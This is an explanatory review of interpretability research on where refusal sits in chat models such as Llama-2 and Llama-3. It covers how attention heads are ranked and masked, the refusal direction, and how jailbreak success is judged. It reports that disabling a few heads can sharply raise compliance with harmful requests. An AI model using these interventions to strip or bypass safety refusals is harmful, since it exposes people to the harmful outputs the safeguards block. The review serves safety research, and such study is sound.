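# Where refusal is located in large language models: evidence from masking attention heads, attention sinks and internal interventions

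## What does it mean to say that refusal sits in a particular part of a model?

Chat models are large language models trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A refusal usually consists of an apology or an "I cannot", followed by a reason. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, want to know which ones produce refusal. They have looked at attention heads, which are small units that copy information from earlier words to later ones, and at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They have also studied a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks its tendency to refuse. Their results seem to conflict. Some teams have eliminated refusal by switching off a handful of heads, while others have switched off heads that clearly carry a refusal signal and seen no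 change. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "located" to make several different claims.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector twice, once from attention and once from a feed-forward network. The running total is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

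x̃_i = x_i + attention(x_1, …, x_i)

new x_i = x̃_i + feed-forward(x̃_i)

Here x_i is the residual stream of the token at position i. The feed-forward network handles one position at a time, so information moves between tokens only through attention. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Since each part only adds to the stream, a researcher can measure what one part contributed and remove it.

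The attention in each layer consists of many heads working in parallel. Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that recurs throughout this literature, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Leaving aside a normalisation step, Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, give the output of one head at position i as

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

where the sum runs over position i and every position before it. The matrix W_OV stays the same for every input. It determines what the head extracts from a token's vector and what it then adds to the stream at position i. The attention weight A_ij sets how much of token j gets through. To find the weights, the head computes a matching score s_ij for each earlier token and applies a function called softmax:

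A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to one, so a head can give more attention to one token only by giving less to others. Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token's score drops to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so the second token now has the largest weight even though its score hasn't changed. A head also can't attend to nothing, which helps explain attention sinks.

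### Refusal training, jailbreaks and access to the weights

Developers train models to refuse mainly through fine-tuning, a further round of training after the model has learned to predict text. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety part of this training as minimising −log p(refusal | harmful request), which means making refusal more probable when a request is harmful. This objective doesn't specify where in the network refusal should arise. Any arrangement of heads and feed-forward layers that makes refusal likely enough will satisfy it, including a redundant one, so two models trained this way may end up with different arrangements.

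A jailbreak is anything that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) defines the task for prompts as finding an input that makes the model give an answer that a judge accepts as meeting a given harmful goal. Changing the model's internals can have the same effect, and interpretability researchers use such changes to study refusal. They keep the request the same, alter one part of the network and check whether the model still refuses.

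Interventions like switching off a head require access to the model's weights, because they overwrite numbers partway through its computation. Users of a hosted model can only send text and get text back. The developers of closed models can intervene in their own systems, but everyone else works with models whose weights are public, such as Llama, Vicuna and Qwen. Most use versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which fit on modest hardware. Arditi and colleagues are unusual in having tested models of up to 72 billion. Researchers don't yet know how well findings from the small models apply to the largest closed ones.

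### Necessary, sufficient, specific

The claim that refusal is located in certain attention heads may mean that the heads are necessary, so that removing them stops refusal. It may instead mean that they are sufficient, so that changing only these heads switches refusal on or off. Or it may mean that they are specific to refusal, so that changing them affects little else about the model.

Removal, or ablation, is the natural test of necessity. Its simplest form is head masking, which sets a head's output to zero. The usual test of sufficiency is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. If the model now refuses a harmless request, the patched activations were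 enough to cause the refusal. Patching is also more targeted than zeroing a head, which removes all the information the head carries, including any about the text's language, topic or harmfulness. A patch between two closely matched prompts changes only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that passing one test usually does not imply passing the other.

The word "sufficient" can still mislead if it isn't clear what something is sufficient for. Yin and colleagues report that suppressing a small number of heads is sufficient to bypass refusal, and they add that real attacks need not work this way. Their experiment is evidence that the model needed those heads to refuse the test prompts, but it does not show that the heads could produce a refusal by themselves.

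Specificity gets less attention, but it matters because a model with enough damage stops refusing when it can no longer produce sensible sentences. A convincing experiment therefore includes a random-head control, which repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen heads, and a check that the altered model still handles ordinary requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats evidence as strong only if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on new examples. It also recommends control interventions that patch unrelated states.

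Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example of how claims can go beyond the evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations shows only that the information is present there. If intervening on the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher can claim that effect under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result covers new jailbreaks. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, which they attribute more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

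They also hold that even a successful ablation does not prove necessity, which they treat as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input with everything else held fixed. That is stricter than common usage in the field. It may be too strict for a single prompt, since a researcher can rerun the same model on the same text with and without a head. Generalizing from the tested prompts to all others is harder to defend.

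### Two heads

Suppose only two heads in a model, A and B, affect refusal, and both respond to harmful requests. Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate if a signal from either head is enough to trigger a refusal, and an AND gate if it takes both.

| | Mask A alone | Mask A and B | Patch A's "harmful" signal into a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough (OR) | Still refuses | Stops refusing | Refuses |
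| Both heads are needed (AND) | Stops refusing | Stops refusing | Answers normally |

In the OR model, masking one head at a time has no effect, because either A or B can trigger the refusal without the other. Each head looks irrelevant, although together they account for the whole behaviour. In the AND model, the same procedure identifies both heads, but the patching test identifies neither. A null result from masking one head therefore does not prove that the head is irrelevant, since another head may be able to trigger the refusal when the first is masked.

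*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) formalizes this with a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, in which contributions add up. Interventions that break a normal run can completely recover AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, while those that restore a broken run can completely recover OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates.

Every head adds its output to the same stream, so it seems natural to think of refusal as depending on a sum. Suppose ten heads each contribute one unit and the model refuses whenever the total is above five. If a researcher masks any four heads, the model still refuses, but masking a fifth stops it. The fifth head looks decisive only because the researcher masked four others first. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on all-or-nothing measures when exploring a network. They prefer the difference between two logits, which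 in this example would change with each head masked.

Real models add a complication called self-repair. In some experiments, removing an important head causes later heads that had contributed little to take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which these later heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% was still visible on a continuous scale, but a yes-or-no measure of refusal could easily miss it.

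Llama-2-7b-chat has 523,776 possible pairs of heads and far too many larger groups to test exhaustively, so researchers first rank the heads by some scoring rule and then mask the top-ranked ones.

### Six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat

An early attempt to locate refusal by patching illustrates these distinctions. *Refusal mechanisms*, a write-up from a Berkeley mentoring programme for alignment research that other posts were citing by April 2024, describes experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat with 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions. Every instruction was the same request to explain how to make something, with only the object changed. Refusal was measured as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the point where the answer begins. This difference was high for every sort of dangerous object and low for pies and teddy bears.

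They then ran the model on a harmless request while patching in activations from a harmful one. Most of the effective places were predictable. Patching the object's own position early in the network effectively swaps one object for another, and patching the last position late in the network swaps the answer. Patching also worked, unexpectedly, at a token of the chat template, the fixed markup around a user's message. This token comes after the object and has no connection with its meaning. When they patched the residual stream there in the early-to-middle layers, the model refused to explain how to make a pie but still talked about pies. The patch had changed the model's representation of danger but left that of the task intact.

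Most of this signal came from attention heads, and six of them stood out. Patching those six alone had only a partial effect, as the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. It refused outright only when the six heads' signal was amplified, and it then also declined to help with a quilt and a poem. The six heads were therefore sufficient to induce a clear refusal, but only when their signal was stronger than the harmful prompts themselves had produced.

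When a reader asked about the reverse experiment, the researchers said they had tried it on harmful requests in two ways. They replaced the six heads' outputs with outputs from a harmless run, and separately they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal, so the six heads are sufficient but not necessary, as in the OR gate. Subtracting the heads' average signal from the residual stream did suppress refusal, an early hint that the signal's direction might matter more than the heads that write it.

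The sample was tiny and covered only one type of harm, although four of the six heads turned up again when the prompt format changed. Later studies have found heads whose removal does weaken refusal. Yin and colleagues, for example, found such heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they selected heads by a different rule, so their result does not contradict the earlier one.

### How to tell whether a model refused

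Larger experiments replace the "Sorry" and "Sure" comparison with full answers, and somebody or something has to decide which answers count as compliance. The standard summary is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer. As Zhou and colleagues define it,

attack success rate = (requests whose answer the judge marks as harmful) / (all harmful requests)

The name comes from research on attacks, but in a masking experiment the "attack" is the masking. The rate also depends on the number of answers per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success and one success is enough, 90 attempts bring the rate to about 60%.

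Keyword matching is a free and perfectly repeatable way to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a typical version, which records a jailbreak when an answer is at least ten characters long, is not an error message from the provider and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This method misses a jailbreak when the model apologises and then complies. Far more often, it counts evasions, nonsense and politely worded refusals as successes. Chao and colleagues compared a phrase-based judge with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The judge wrongly reported a jailbreak in 64.2% of the cases where the experts saw none, and missed 9.1% of those the experts found. Some of the false alarms probably come from the 100 harmless examples in the set, since an ordinary answer to a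 harmless question contains no apology.

The other common judge is a classifier, a second language model that reads the answer and labels it. Its errors depend on what it was trained to detect. In the same comparison, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which reads the harmful request along with the answer, had a false-alarm rate of 26.8% and missed 12.7% of jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a general safety filter, had a false-alarm rate of only 9.0% but missed 60.9% of jailbreaks. The HarmBench classifier has done better in more recent tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that it agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 answers. JADES, the best of the six judges in that study, reached 92.3% by breaking each request into sub-questions and scoring them separately. JADES had some advantage because its designers had compiled those 400 answers, but it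 also came first on a second dataset from another team.

The choice of judge can change the results by more than the effect under study. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. The average success rate was 68.3% by keywords, 20.0% by a classifier and 26.8% by a language model that followed a scoring rubric. For one method, which involved translation, the rate was 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the rubric. The researchers read 50 of that method's final answers and found that 31 translated the request back into English without answering it. They had not validated the rubric judge on their own data, so its figures can't be treated as the true rates either.

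Experiments that mask attention heads are especially prone to this problem, because masking can garble a model's language and garbled text contains no refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores for each intervention. One is based on a list of refusal phrases, and the other uses Llama Guard 2, a later version of the safety filter, to classify whether the answer is harmful. If the refusal phrases vanish but harmful answers do not become more common, the masking may have damaged the model's ability to write without affecting anything specific to refusal.

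## How do researchers pick out the attention heads that matter for refusal?

The most direct way to rank a model's attention heads would be to mask each one in turn, give the model a set of harmful requests and count the refusals. Zhou and colleagues estimate that for Llama-2-7b-chat this would take about 850 hours, or five weeks, on one A100 (a data-centre graphics processor), even with answers capped at 128 tokens. Researchers therefore use a quicker calculation that they expect to track how much masking each head affects refusal.

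Researchers have tried several methods. Some compare the model's output with and without a head, while others measure what the head adds to the residual stream or which tokens it attends to. A recent method learns which heads to select through training. These methods pick heads in different layers of the same model, so a claim about "safety heads" means little unless it specifies how they were selected.

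### Comparing the model with and without a head

Zhou and colleagues call their score Ships, short for Safety Head ImPortant Score. To compute it, they run the model on a harmful request and record its probabilities for the next token. They then disable one head and run the same request again. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two results, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

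Ships(q, h) = Σ_v p(v) · ln [ p(v) / p_h(v) ]

Here q is the request and h is the head. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the token's probability in the intact model and p_h(v) is its probability with the head disabled. If disabling the head changes nothing, the score is zero.

Suppose a model always begins its answer with either "Sorry" (probability 0.9) or "Sure" (0.1). Disabling head A makes the two equally likely, which gives a KL divergence score of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Disabling head B raises "Sorry" to 0.99, which gives about 0.14. Head A supports refusal and head B works against it, but both get positive scores because KL divergence is never negative. A head that affects only the wording of a refusal, such as whether it opens with "Sorry" or "I cannot", would also get a positive score.

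Zhou and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice. Refusals of different harmful requests are very similar, and removing most heads has little effect, so they treat any departure from the usual probabilities as a likely shift towards compliance. The argument is fairly good for models that already refuse almost everything. If "Sorry" starts at 0.99, a head whose removal raises it to 0.999 scores only 0.014, so heads like B can't rank very high. The argument is weaker at ruling out heads that affect only the wording of a refusal.

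The score also depends on how the researcher disables the head. Zhou and colleagues use two methods, each of which produces its own ranking of heads. Head masking shrinks the head's output almost to zero. Uniform-attention ablation instead shrinks the head's matching scores, which forces it to attend equally to all earlier tokens. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, every score drops to about 0 and each token gets a third of the attention. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it now writes an average over the whole text so far.

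A Ships score applies to a single request. To rank heads over a whole set of harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues switch from output probabilities to internal activations. They take the residual stream at the top layer for each request, stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix M, and factor it by singular value decomposition:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of U, known as a left singular vector, contains one number per request. The first few columns capture the strongest patterns in how the model represents the set. The researchers compute U for the intact model and again with a head disabled, keep the first r columns of each, and measure the angles between the two subspaces that these columns span:

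Ships(Q, h) = φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_r, where φ_i = arccos σ_i

Q is the set of requests. The σ_i are the singular values of the product of the two sets of columns, and the φ_i are the principal angles between the subspaces. When the subspaces coincide, every σ_i is 1 and every angle is 0. If r is 1, the score is the angle between two vectors. For example, for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), σ is 0.8 and the angle is about 37 degrees.

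Because Q contains only harmful requests, the score measures how much disabling a head rearranges their activations relative to one another, not whether the model refuses them. A head that helped the model tell fraud from violence could score highly without contributing to the refusal of either. The score can also miss a change that affects every request alike. If disabling a head rotated all the activations in the same way, U would stay the same and the score would be zero. The evidence that these heads matter for refusal therefore has to come from a separate test, in which Zhou and colleagues disable them and measure how refusal changes.

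Heads may also work in groups, and Llama-2-7b-chat has about 9.3 trillion different sets of five heads. To avoid scoring them all, Zhou and colleagues use a greedy search called Sahara, the Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. Disable the current group together with one further head, and compute the dataset version of Ships.
3. Repeat this for every head in the model, and add the head with the highest score to the group.
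4. Go back to step 2 until the group reaches the chosen size, typically no more than five.

Finding a group of five takes about 5,100 scores instead of trillions. However, Sahara never revisits a choice, and it scores each new head only together with those already chosen. Suppose heads A and B are in the OR arrangement, where either can trigger a refusal alone. Both might score below other heads in the first round, and the search might never test them together. Ships is a continuous measure, so it could still detect a partial effect from either head alone.

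Zhou and colleagues report that their method, Ships, took 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for masking each head and generating full answers. They extrapolated that estimate from partial runs and give the same figure for ACDC, an established algorithm that finds circuits by removing connections from a network. The roughly 140-fold reduction is plausible because Ships needs one pass through the model for each request, whereas generating a 128-token answer needs 128 passes.

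### Measuring what a head writes

Since every head adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can also score a head without disabling it, by checking how much of its output points along the refusal direction. This direction, r, is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, call their version RDSHA, for Refusal Direction-Guided Safety Head Ablation. They run the model once on a harmful prompt, take the vector O_h that each head adds to the stream at the last token, and compute

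s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

The dot product in the numerator is large when the two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. Dividing by the length of r gives the length of the head's projection on the refusal direction. Researchers then rank the heads by this value and mask the top ones, repeating the ranking for every prompt.

A two-dimensional example shows what the score picks up. Let r be (3, 4), which has length 5.

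| Head | Writes | O_h · r / ‖r‖ | RDSHA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (−2, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

Head C writes the longest vector but scores zero because none of it lies along r. Heads A and B tie for first place because the formula takes the absolute value, even though A pushes the model towards refusal and B pushes it away. A signed score would separate them. Masking both would not change the amount of refusal signal in the stream. RDSHA's ranking can therefore include heads that oppose refusal, and the number of heads that Huang and colleagues need to mask may not match the number that support it.

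The formula also contains no comparison with harmless prompts. A head that writes the same large amount along r for every request would rank high on every harmful prompt without detecting harm. Huang and colleagues found that the top 50 heads in Llama-2 were much the same across 50 harmful prompts, and that certain heads in layers 12 and 16 always ranked near the top. They interpret this to mean that the same heads consistently handle safety, but it could also mean that some of these heads have a large constant output. Scoring the same heads on harmless prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

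RDSHA can also miss important heads in early layers. It compares every head with the same r, usually extracted from a middle layer, but an early head may write its signal in a different form that a later head then converts. Suppose r is (1, 0) and an early head writes (0, 1), which gives it an RDSHA score of zero. A later head reads this vector, swaps the two numbers and adds (1, 0) to the stream. Only the later head gets a positive score, even though the refusal signal began with the early one.

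Yin and colleagues address this by tracing the refusal direction backwards. They use a fact from linear algebra: if a matrix W turns x into Wx, then

(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

The vector Wᵀr therefore gives the input that would produce output along r. In the example, W is the swap and Wᵀr is (0, 1), exactly what the early head wrote. Yin and colleagues start at layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where they found the best refusal direction for each model, and work back one layer at a time:

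r_(l−1) = Σ_h (W_OV,h)ᵀ r_l

Here W_OV is the matrix that determines what a head extracts and writes, and the sum runs over all heads in layer l. A head's score is the signed projection of its output onto the traced direction for its layer, measured at the end of the user's instruction.

The tracing is approximate because it ignores normalisation, the feed-forward layers and how much attention each later head pays to the position in question. As published, the update also omits r_l itself, so it follows signals that pass through a head in every layer but misses those that stay in the stream unchanged. RDSHA counts only what a head writes directly along r, so it misses signals that reach r through later heads. A complete linear trace would add the two routes together.

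### Sorting heads by how they respond to a jailbreak

Yin and colleagues use these scores to find which heads respond to a harmful request and how that response changes when a jailbreak succeeds. They collect scores on ordinary instructions, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on the same harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts that worked. Out of roughly 10,000 jailbreak attempts, only 378 met these conditions for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

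For each head, they then measure how far its scores on two kinds of prompt overlap. They fit a smooth curve to each set of scores and take the area that the two curves share:

overlap = ∫ min( p_1(s), p_2(s) ) ds

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two curves. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no area. If a head's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 2 on harmless requests and between 1 and 3 on harmful ones, the overlap would be 0.5, the cut-off Yin and colleagues use. They report that the classification is stable for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6.

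A head passes the first filter if its scores on harmless and harmful requests overlap by less than half. Yin and colleagues then compare its scores on plain harmful requests with its scores on the successful jailbreaks. If these overlap by more than half, the head responds to harm in much the same way in both cases, and they call it "harmful-salient". If the overlap is smaller, the head is "adversarially compromised" when its average score falls under the jailbreak and "safety-aligned" when it rises.

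In Llama-3-8B, they counted 21 compromised and 17 safety-aligned heads, compared with 20 and 19 in Llama-2-7B. Another 80 heads in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2 were harmful-salient. In total, 118 of the 416 heads they examined in Llama-3 (28%) and 82 of the 480 in Llama-2 (17%) distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Information about harm is therefore fairly widespread in these layers, even if only a small number of heads affect refusal.

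The label "safety-aligned" can mislead. The model obeyed every jailbreak prompt in the data, so these heads' stronger-than-usual signal was not enough to produce a refusal. The compromised heads are better candidates for a role in the decision, because their signal drops when refusal disappears. That is only a correlation, which Yin and colleagues follow up by intervening on the heads. It also depends on the jailbreaks they collected, since different prompts might suppress different heads.

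### Measuring where a head attends

Chat models often receive a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. It may tell the model to refuse harmful requests. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, reason that a model can follow these instructions only if it attends to them, and they rank heads by the share of attention that falls on the system prompt while the model writes its answer. Their Safety Attention Score is

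SAS(h) = (1/|O|) Σ_(i in O) Σ_(j in S) A_ij

where A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, O is the set of positions in the answer and S is the set of positions in the system prompt. If the answer has two tokens and a head gives the system prompt 70% of its attention at the first and 50% at the second, its score is 0.6. Srivastava and Panda average the scores over 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. In Llama-3-8B, the top 20 heads range from 0.59 down to 0.23.

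The score doesn't measure what a head writes, so two heads with identical attention weights get identical scores even if one copies the instruction to refuse and the other copies punctuation. It also isn't adjusted for the system prompt's share of the text. If the system prompt makes up a quarter of the text, a head that attends evenly to everything scores 0.25, which would be enough for a place in the Llama-3 top 20. Finally, the score counts only direct attention from the answer to the system prompt. Tokens in the user's message can also attend to the system prompt, and heads can then pass that information on to the answer.

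Attention sinks may cause a more serious problem. A sink is a token that draws attention regardless of its meaning, and it is often the first token in the text. Srivastava and Panda number the system-prompt positions from 1, so their definition includes the first token, and they describe no step that excludes it. A head that placed 60% of its attention on the first token and none on the instructions would score at least 0.6, higher than any head they list for Llama-3-8B. Some of the heads they call safety-critical may therefore just be heads that attend strongly to a sink.

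This possible confound is an inference from the definition. Srivastava and Panda do not report how much of each score comes from the first token, so the size of the effect is unknown, and sinks vary in strength across layers. Recomputing the scores without the first token would be a quick check. Another would be to swap the system prompt for one of the same length on an unrelated subject, which should change the behaviour of heads that depend on the safety instructions but not of heads that attend to a sink.

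Models can also refuse without a system prompt. Zhou and colleagues leave it out to find the safety behaviour that training put into the model. In one of their settings, Llama-2-7b-chat complied with only about 4% of harmful requests before they disabled any heads. Heads that attend to the system prompt may strengthen refusal, but at least Llama-2 does not need them to refuse.

### Training a set of switches

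Ships, RDSHA and the attention score all rate each head separately. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a whole set of parts at once. It gives every attention head and every neuron, or unit, in the feed-forward layers a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. The 1,024 heads alone allow 2^1024 combinations, so the researchers use training to find a good one.

The training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers in whatever direction reduces an error. It needs quantities that can change gradually, and a switch can't. Each switch u therefore gets an underlying number z_u, which a standard function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

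m_u = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_u))

When the model runs, the method rounds m_u to 0 or 1, so the part is fully on or fully off. The method ignores this rounding when it works out how to adjust z_u. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, lets the model train under the same conditions in which the researchers later test it. Without the technique, the switches did much more damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 41.9% without it and 67.6% with it.

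In its general form, SafeSeek minimises

D_KL( full model ‖ switched model ) + λ Σ_u m_u

The KL term keeps the answers close to those of the full model, and the sum penalises every switch that stays on. The constant λ sets the balance between them. For refusal, Yu and colleagues train two sets of switches together. One turns off a few parts so that the remaining network stops refusing harmful requests. The other leaves on only a few parts, which are trained to refuse without the rest. Another penalty reduces the overlap between the two networks.

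One search looks for the parts necessary for refusal and the other for parts sufficient to produce it, and their results differ. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the heads (31 of them) and 0.79% of the neurons stopped refusal. The network that refused by itself kept only 0.32% of the heads, about three, but 1.38% of the neurons. Yu and colleagues describe both as the model's safety circuit, although sets of such different sizes can't be the same. The evidence for the second is weaker. Its reported attack success rate is zero, but a network with almost all its heads switched off could also score zero by writing nonsense.

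The number of heads also depends on what else the method can select. When Yu and colleagues allowed switches only on heads, the share of heads selected rose from 3.03% to 8.89%, or 91 heads, and removing them had less effect on refusal. This suggests that feed-forward neurons also contribute to refusal in this model, and that a method limited to attention heads would miss their contribution or attribute it to the wrong components.

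Learned switches have a clear advantage over the other rules because their training goal includes refusal itself. They also find combinations that a greedy search could miss, and Yu and colleagues put the training time at about half an hour. But other sets of heads might work too. In the earlier example of ten heads that each add one unit, masking any five stops refusal. There are 252 such sets, and the penalty on switches doesn't favor any of them, so a second training run might return different heads. Yu and colleagues' selection also worked on harmful requests from a separate benchmark, so it isn't tied to the training prompts, though this doesn't show that it is unique.

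### Why the rankings disagree

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both have 32 layers, which researchers number from 0, nearest the input, to 31. The rules place their heads as follows.

| Rule | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ships and Sahara (Zhou and colleagues) | Mainly early layers; top head in layer 2 | Not tested |
| RDSHA (Huang and colleagues) | Middle to upper layers, with the most consistent heads in 12 and 16 | Similar to Llama-2, by the researchers' description |
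| Back-tracing, compromised heads (Yin and colleagues) | Mostly 0–3 | Mostly 0–3 |
| Back-tracing, safety-aligned heads (Yin and colleagues) | Mostly 5–12 | Mostly 5–12 |
| Attention to the system prompt (Srivastava and Panda) | Not tested | 0–18, with nearly half of the top 20 in layer 0 |
| Learned switches (Yu and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested; they used the later Llama-3.1-8B |

The sharpest contrast is between Sahara and RDSHA, which, as Huang and colleagues note, favour opposite parts of the same model. Much of the gap probably comes from how each rule scores heads. Ships measures everything that changes when a head is removed, including changes in later heads that relied on it. A head in layer 2 has 29 layers above it, so a small disturbance there can affect many later layers. RDSHA scores a head only by what it writes along the refusal direction, which Yin and colleagues find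 reliably in middle layers but rarely in early ones. An early head that helps to detect harm and a middle head that writes the refusal signal could therefore belong to one process, with each rule picking out a different stage. That would reconcile the two results, but it remains a hypothesis. Yin and colleagues leave tracing the flow of information between their early and middle heads to future work.

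Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers looked. Yin and colleagues examined only layers 0 to 14 in Llama-2 and 0 to 12 in Llama-3, because they traced backwards from the layer where they measured the refusal direction. Their method therefore could not have found compromised heads in the upper half of the network, including the layer-16 heads that RDSHA ranks highly.

The studies also use different prompts. Zhou and colleagues use either the bare request or a plain query-and-answer layout, without the chat markup that Llama-2 normally receives. A head that responds to that markup might score low in their experiments and high in others. Srivastava and Panda can't compute their score without a system prompt, and Yin and colleagues can't classify a head as compromised without successful jailbreaks. A head could therefore matter in one of these settings and not in another.

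Yu and colleagues define Ships differently from the original KL score. Their version is the average drop in the probability of refusal after a head is disabled, with any increase counted as zero. The original has no such restriction, so head B in the earlier two-token example would score zero under their version instead of 0.14.

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the selection rule affects which heads rank highest, since they changed only how they disabled a head. With the same model and scoring formula, the top ten heads under uniform-attention ablation barely overlapped with the top ten under head masking. Under either method, however, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, both fine-tuned from the same base model, shared many of their highest-ranked heads, so the rankings are not just noise. Rankings based on head masking did vary more across sets of harmful requests than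 those based on uniform-attention ablation.

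## What happens to refusal when those heads are masked?

A ranking identifies heads that may matter for refusal. To test whether a model needs them, researchers disable the top-ranked heads and compare the model's answers to harmful requests with those of the intact model. Four of the teams whose selection rules appear above have done this, and their results range from an almost total loss of refusal to no measurable change. However, their experiments also differ in most other respects.

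| Study | Chat models | Heads disabled | Harmful requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | 1 to 5, mainly by uniform-attention ablation | AdvBench, JailbreakBench, Malicious Instruct | Refusal phrases, plus filters for short or repetitive text |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B, Qwen2-7B | Up to 200, by masking | 50 from AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 |
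| Srivastava and Panda | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | 5 to 20, by masking | 50 from HarmBench | Refusal phrases |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | In Llama, 31 with some neurons or 91 alone, by masking | LLM-LAT, AgentHarm | Llama Guard 3 |

AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and LLM-LAT are collections of harmful requests. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, which carry out several steps on a user's behalf.

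### One head in Llama-2

In the oldest of these results, from 2024, Zhou and colleagues disabled a single head in Llama-2-7b-chat, and the attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b, which refuses less reliably to begin with, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. They used uniform-attention ablation rather than masking, so the disabled head still wrote to the residual stream.

The rates are averages over three sets of requests. For each request, the researchers disabled the head with the highest Ships score, so "a single head" does not mean the same head every time. They also tried disabling one fixed head for a whole set, using the dataset version of the score to choose it. This worked almost as well in Llama-2, raising attack success by 63 percentage points on Malicious Instruct and 58 on JailbreakBench, compared with 66 and 62 when they chose a head for each request. In Vicuna, disabling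 the fixed head added only 13 and 24 points. The evidence that one particular head matters for refusal in general therefore comes mainly from Llama-2.

Disabling more heads helped only a little. With fixed groups in Llama-2, the increase on Malicious Instruct peaked at 72 points for three heads and fell to 66 for five. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to nonsense responses, which become more common as they remove heads and which their judge counts as failed attacks. When they chose heads separately for each request, the increase fell from 66 points with one head to 28 with two. Nonsense may explain this drop too, but Ships doesn't distinguish heads that support refusal from heads that oppose it, so removing the second head may sometimes have made refusal more likely. The published rates don't separate the two explanations.

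The judge matters here because ablation changed how the models wrote. The researchers read some of the altered answers, added phrases to a standard list of refusal keywords, and counted an answer as harmless if it repeated itself or stopped before 32 tokens. Their list includes ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible", so it probably counts some compliant answers as refusals. It can also count a long, evasive answer as compliance if the answer contains none of the listed words. The keyword scores alone don't show which error was larger, but neither seems likely to produce a jump from 4% to 64%.

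Zhou and colleagues also ran the computationally intensive test that Ships was meant to avoid. They disabled each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and generated full answers to requests from JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. Disabling most heads made almost no difference, and the few heads that did matter were the same on both sets. For single heads, this is better than a random-head control because it covers every possible choice, but it doesn't test the effect of disabling groups of heads.

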